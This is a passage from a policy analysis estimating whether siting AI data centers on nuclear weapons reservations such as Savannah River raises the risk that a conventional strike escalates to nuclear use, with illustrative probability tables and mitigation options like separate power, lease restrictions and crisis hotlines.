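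Perceptions in the township probably changed much faster than any foreign war plan. In August 2025 the board wanted the university to move the center to a site near Willow Run, also in the township. The move would have kept the center away from the river but hardly reduced the danger of an attack on the community. Seven months later, after the strikes on Amazon, the board opposed the center anywhere in the township. Residents' fears are therefore a poor guide to *p*, the chance of a non-nuclear strike on the compute. They may be a better guide to *q*, the chance that such a strike leads to nuclear use, because frightened voters would pressure the president after an attack.

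At the March meeting, trustee Karen Lovejoy Roe asked why Los Alamos didn't build the center where it would make plutonium pits, in New Mexico or South Carolina. One reason is that the laboratory is running out of space and water at Los Alamos, according to Rohde. But Roe's suggestion would put the computers on a weapons site, possibly Savannah River.

### The nuclear sponge

Roe's suggestion resembles an old argument for keeping nuclear missiles in thinly populated places. Supporters of the missile silos call them a "nuclear sponge" because warheads aimed at them can't hit anything else. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles in 450 silos across parts of Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado. An attacker that wanted to destroy the missiles before launch would probably aim two warheads at each silo, or 900 in all, which is more than half of Russia's deployed long-range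 warheads.

The Intercept's comparison of data centers to missile silos holds for the worry about living near a target. It doesn't hold for the "sponge", the idea that silos draw warheads away from other places, because that requires hundreds of hard targets. One or two warheads would be enough to destroy a data center at Savannah River, as the blast calculation showed. Putting the computers there would therefore spare another town one or two warheads in a nuclear war, which would matter a great deal to that town but would barely reduce the harm to the country as a whole.

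The sponge argument is also about how many people die once a nuclear war has started. The sponge doesn't make war less likely, and critics of the silos think the silos make it more likely, because a president who believed the missiles were about to be destroyed would have only minutes to decide whether to launch them. People downwind would also be in danger, since attacks on silos would probably use ground-level explosions, which produce heavy fallout.

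The argument does apply to a non-nuclear strike in one respect, because fewer people would die at a remote site. The township says the planned substation in Michigan would be 500 feet from a housing community. If a drone missed the substation and killed families, the president would face far more pressure to retaliate than if the drone had landed in a South Carolina pine forest. A weapons site therefore reduces the danger from civilian deaths but adds the chance that officials misjudge what the attacker meant to hit. An isolated site with no weapons work would avoid both problems.

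### Comparing the two products

Co-location adds to the escalation risk only if *p* × *q* is larger on the nuclear site than for the same compute elsewhere.

The figures below are illustrative. Suppose that over twenty years a rival has a 2 percent chance of striking the data center at an ordinary location, and that such a strike has a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use:

2% × 1% = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

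Now suppose that a weapons site halves the chance of a strike, because the rival is more cautious, but triples the chance of nuclear use afterward:

1% × 3% = 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300

Co-location has increased the risk by half, even though an attack is now less likely. The two locations are equally dangerous when *p* on the site is one third of *p* elsewhere, here about 0.67 percent. In general, the break-even point is where

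*p* on site / *p* elsewhere = *q* elsewhere / *q* on site

The values of *q* in this example are much lower than the 5 and 20 percent in the first invented example, and the case record can't show which are closer to the truth. The choice matters more for how much risk the weapons site adds than for whether it adds any. If all the values of *q* were ten times as high, the weapons site would still be 50 percent more dangerous than the alternative.

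The next table varies both inputs for the weapons site. The figure to compare them with is 0.02 percent, the risk elsewhere.

| Chance of a strike on the site | Nuclear use after 1% of strikes | After 2% | After 3% | After 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.010% | 0.020% | 0.030% | 0.050% |
| 1.5% | 0.015% | 0.030% | 0.045% | 0.075% |
| 2% | 0.020% | 0.040% | 0.060% | 0.100% |

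The upper left of the table applies to Savannah River only if the weapons work there strongly deters attackers. Past cases give little support for that, given what Ukraine has attacked in Russia. Iran seems to have avoided the reactor at Dimona, so some caution is plausible, but assuming that it would cut *p* by two thirds looks optimistic.

The rise in *q* is harder to estimate. Misreadings, stray weapons and pressure to retaliate could all raise it, but none of them is likely to lead to nuclear use by itself, so a tripling could be an overestimate. If *q* rose by only half and *p* fell by a quarter, the risk on the site would be 0.0225 percent, barely different from the risk elsewhere. The risk is probably somewhat higher at Savannah River than at an ordinary location, but the size of the difference is a guess.

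At Paducah and Portsmouth, both ratios are probably close to one, because neither site has a working weapons plant to deter the attacker or confuse the defender. The sites do still have some contaminated old buildings, and headlines would still use the word "nuclear". If those raised *q* from 1 to 1.1 percent and left *p* unchanged, the risk would rise from 0.02 to 0.022 percent.

The answer also depends on the alternative site. If the alternative to Savannah River were a suburb, where a strike could kill hundreds of people, *q* there might be 2 percent instead of 1 percent. The risk there would then be 0.04 percent, higher than the 0.03 percent on the weapons site. A fair comparison uses a realistic alternative, which for a one-gigawatt commercial campus is usually cheap land with good power lines and few neighbors.

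There is a bigger problem with counting a lower *p* as a benefit. A rival that decided not to bomb Savannah River might bomb a data center in Texas instead. Suppose that happened every time. In the illustrative example, the country would keep its 0.03 percent risk at the weapons site and gain another 0.01 percent from the strikes that moved:

(1% × 3%) + (1% × 1%) = 0.04%

That is double the risk without co-location, and there is no longer a break-even point. If attackers always move on to another data center, a weapons site adds to the national risk whenever *q* is higher there, unless it deters every attacker. How often they would move on depends on what they want. A country trying to frighten investors could attack almost any large data center, but one trying to stop a particular model from being trained would have to attack the site where the chips were, or give up.

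### A campaign against many data centers

A rival determined to slow American AI would have little reason to attack just one campus, since developers could move the work to another. It would have to plan to attack several, and then decide whether to include those on nuclear sites.

Take an invented campaign against twelve data centers, and assume that each strike has an independent 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use. The chance that at least one does so is

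1 − 0.99^12 = 11.4%

If one of the twelve is on an active weapons site, with a 3 percent chance, the total becomes

1 − (0.99^11 × 0.97) = 13.2%

If the attacker spares the weapons site, the total falls to 10.5 percent. Most of the danger comes from bombing the United States a dozen times, and including the weapons site adds a couple of percentage points.

The strikes wouldn't really be independent, because US leaders would be reacting to the whole campaign. The strike on Savannah River could be less dangerous if it came last, because after eleven data centers in several states had burned, officials could easily guess why the attacker hit the twelfth. It could be much more dangerous if it came first, when there was no pattern to explain it. A president who had seen a dozen attacks in a day might also conclude that the attacker was planning something larger.

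An attacker could spare Savannah River, a nuclear weapons site, and give up almost nothing. Suppose again, unrealistically, that a single project had nine months of work left and used all 31 GW of the five big planned campuses and no other compute. Destroying every campus except Savannah River would leave the project 1 GW, and the remaining work would take about 23 years instead of nine months.

Sparing Paducah and Portsmouth as well would leave 12.8 GW, about 41 percent of the total, and let the project finish in about 22 months, which would ruin the campaign. So a rival has a strong reason to distinguish the active site from the former ones and to treat the old uranium plants as ordinary data center sites.

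If rivals did spare Savannah River because of its tritium plant, American developers might notice, which would give them a reason to train their most important model there. A gigawatt could be enough for a decisive part of the work. Rivals would then have more to lose by sparing the site, so the protection would break down once developers relied on it, when the stakes were highest. A rival could also easily accuse the United States of using nuclear weapons work as a shield.

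### Choices that would change the risk

The most direct way to reduce *q* is to build the Savannah River project on land with no active weapons work. NNSA has not yet awarded a final lease, so moving the project now would be cheaper than moving it after construction starts. Amentum would lose the work it has done, and the area around the site would lose some jobs if the project moved away.

A developer on private land may also face more local resistance. In April, Ypsilanti Township's local water authority imposed a twelve-month moratorium on service to data centers, and in August the township passed a moratorium on large electrical infrastructure. The university threatened to sue over the water, according to 404 Media. It is exempt from local zoning, but a commercial developer would not be. Companies do find other places to build, however, including sites for the eleven other projects in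 the Savannah River basin.

A less drastic choice is to build on the reservation but far from the tritium buildings and the planned pit plant. The distance would make an attack on the data center much less likely to hit them by accident, and it would help officials see quickly that the weapons work was intact. The developer would pay for longer roads, water pipes and power lines, and would probably have to clear more forest. High-voltage lines usually cost a few million dollars a mile, which is little compared with the tens of billions a gigawatt data center costs. The site farthest from the tritium plant may not be the safest, though, because land near the boundary could be closer to people living outside the reservation.

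Power supply deserves as much attention as distance. If the data center and the weapons plants shared a substation, an attacker trying to stop only the computers could black out both. In the Michigan project, the university is paying for a substation that will serve only the center, and backup generators will cover just 10 percent of the center's load. An attacker could therefore shut down most of the computing by destroying that substation, without cutting anyone else's power.

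Giving the data center its own electrical equipment would lower *q* but might raise *p*, because an easy target with limited side effects is more tempting. It is probably a good trade at Savannah River, where a failure that hit both the data center and the weapons plants would be very easy to misread. The second set of equipment would cost money, and the department would also give up the chance to use the data center's roughly two gigawatts of generation as a backup for the weapons plants.

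The computers' workload could affect the risk more than any of these other factors, because important military work at Savannah River would raise both *p* and *q*. Doubling both in the illustrative example increases the risk from 0.03 to 0.12 percent.

Military work would also weaken the data center's legal protection from attack. Lawyers at US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, wrote in 2015 that the law protects civilian infrastructure in nuclear as well as conventional war, and explained when infrastructure loses that protection (Nautilus Institute's *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (2026) summarizes the paper). León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a military's decision to share commercial computers with civilians could itself raise legal concerns if it made a strike more likely.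 Yet outsiders might not be able to tell that a data center does both military and civilian work. Google says that even top-secret military work can run in data centers it manages.

The Energy Department could write a ban on military and weapons work into the lease. The government would then have to pay to do that work elsewhere, perhaps at a site like the Michigan project. Los Alamos would still need computers to simulate warheads, and a ban at Savannah River could push some of them to a place with more people nearby. The escalation risk would probably still be lower, because a 50-megawatt research center is a much less attractive target than a gigawatt campus that also serves the military.

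A public statement about the work is easier to make but also easier to doubt. The University of Michigan has promised that its center "will not provide real-time operational support" in any conflict or national emergency. NNSA could make the same promise about Savannah River, which would remove one reason for a wartime attack if the enemy believed it. But university officials admit that they will mostly not know what Los Alamos does in its part of the building, according to Rohde, so they could not confirm their own promise. A rival would have even less reason to trust NNSA unless NNSA let outsiders check. The promise would also stop the government from using the chips for operational support in a war, when it might badly want them.

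More simply, officials could stop calling the data center program a new Manhattan Project. They could also decline to designate a commercial campus as a critical defense facility unless it is one. They would lose a slogan that may help win support and money, and perhaps some legal tools for protecting the campus's power supply.

The last choice is how the two governments communicate before and after an attack. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. If a Chinese strike or cyberattack hit the Savannah River data center, China could use such a channel to say that it had not aimed at the tritium plant and that no further attack was coming, which would lower *q*. Before any strike, the United States could use it to explain a sudden burst of activity at a data center, which might lower *p*.

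The channel might cover only accidents involving AI systems, not deliberate attacks. It would also work only if someone answered, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. US officials would have good reason to distrust a message from a country that had just bombed South Carolina, especially if believing it meant waiting to respond.

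A channel costs little money, but an attacker could use it to stall, and a president could lose political support for talking to the attacker. It would be most useful if the two governments agreed in advance on what each would report, including which buildings on a shared site are used for weapons work. Washington might not want to identify those buildings to Beijing. The channel also leaves out Russia, which is better able than China to hit these sites with conventional missiles. In the 1980s, Washington and Moscow created their own link for messages about nuclear risks, and they could use it for the same purpose if both still trusted it enough.
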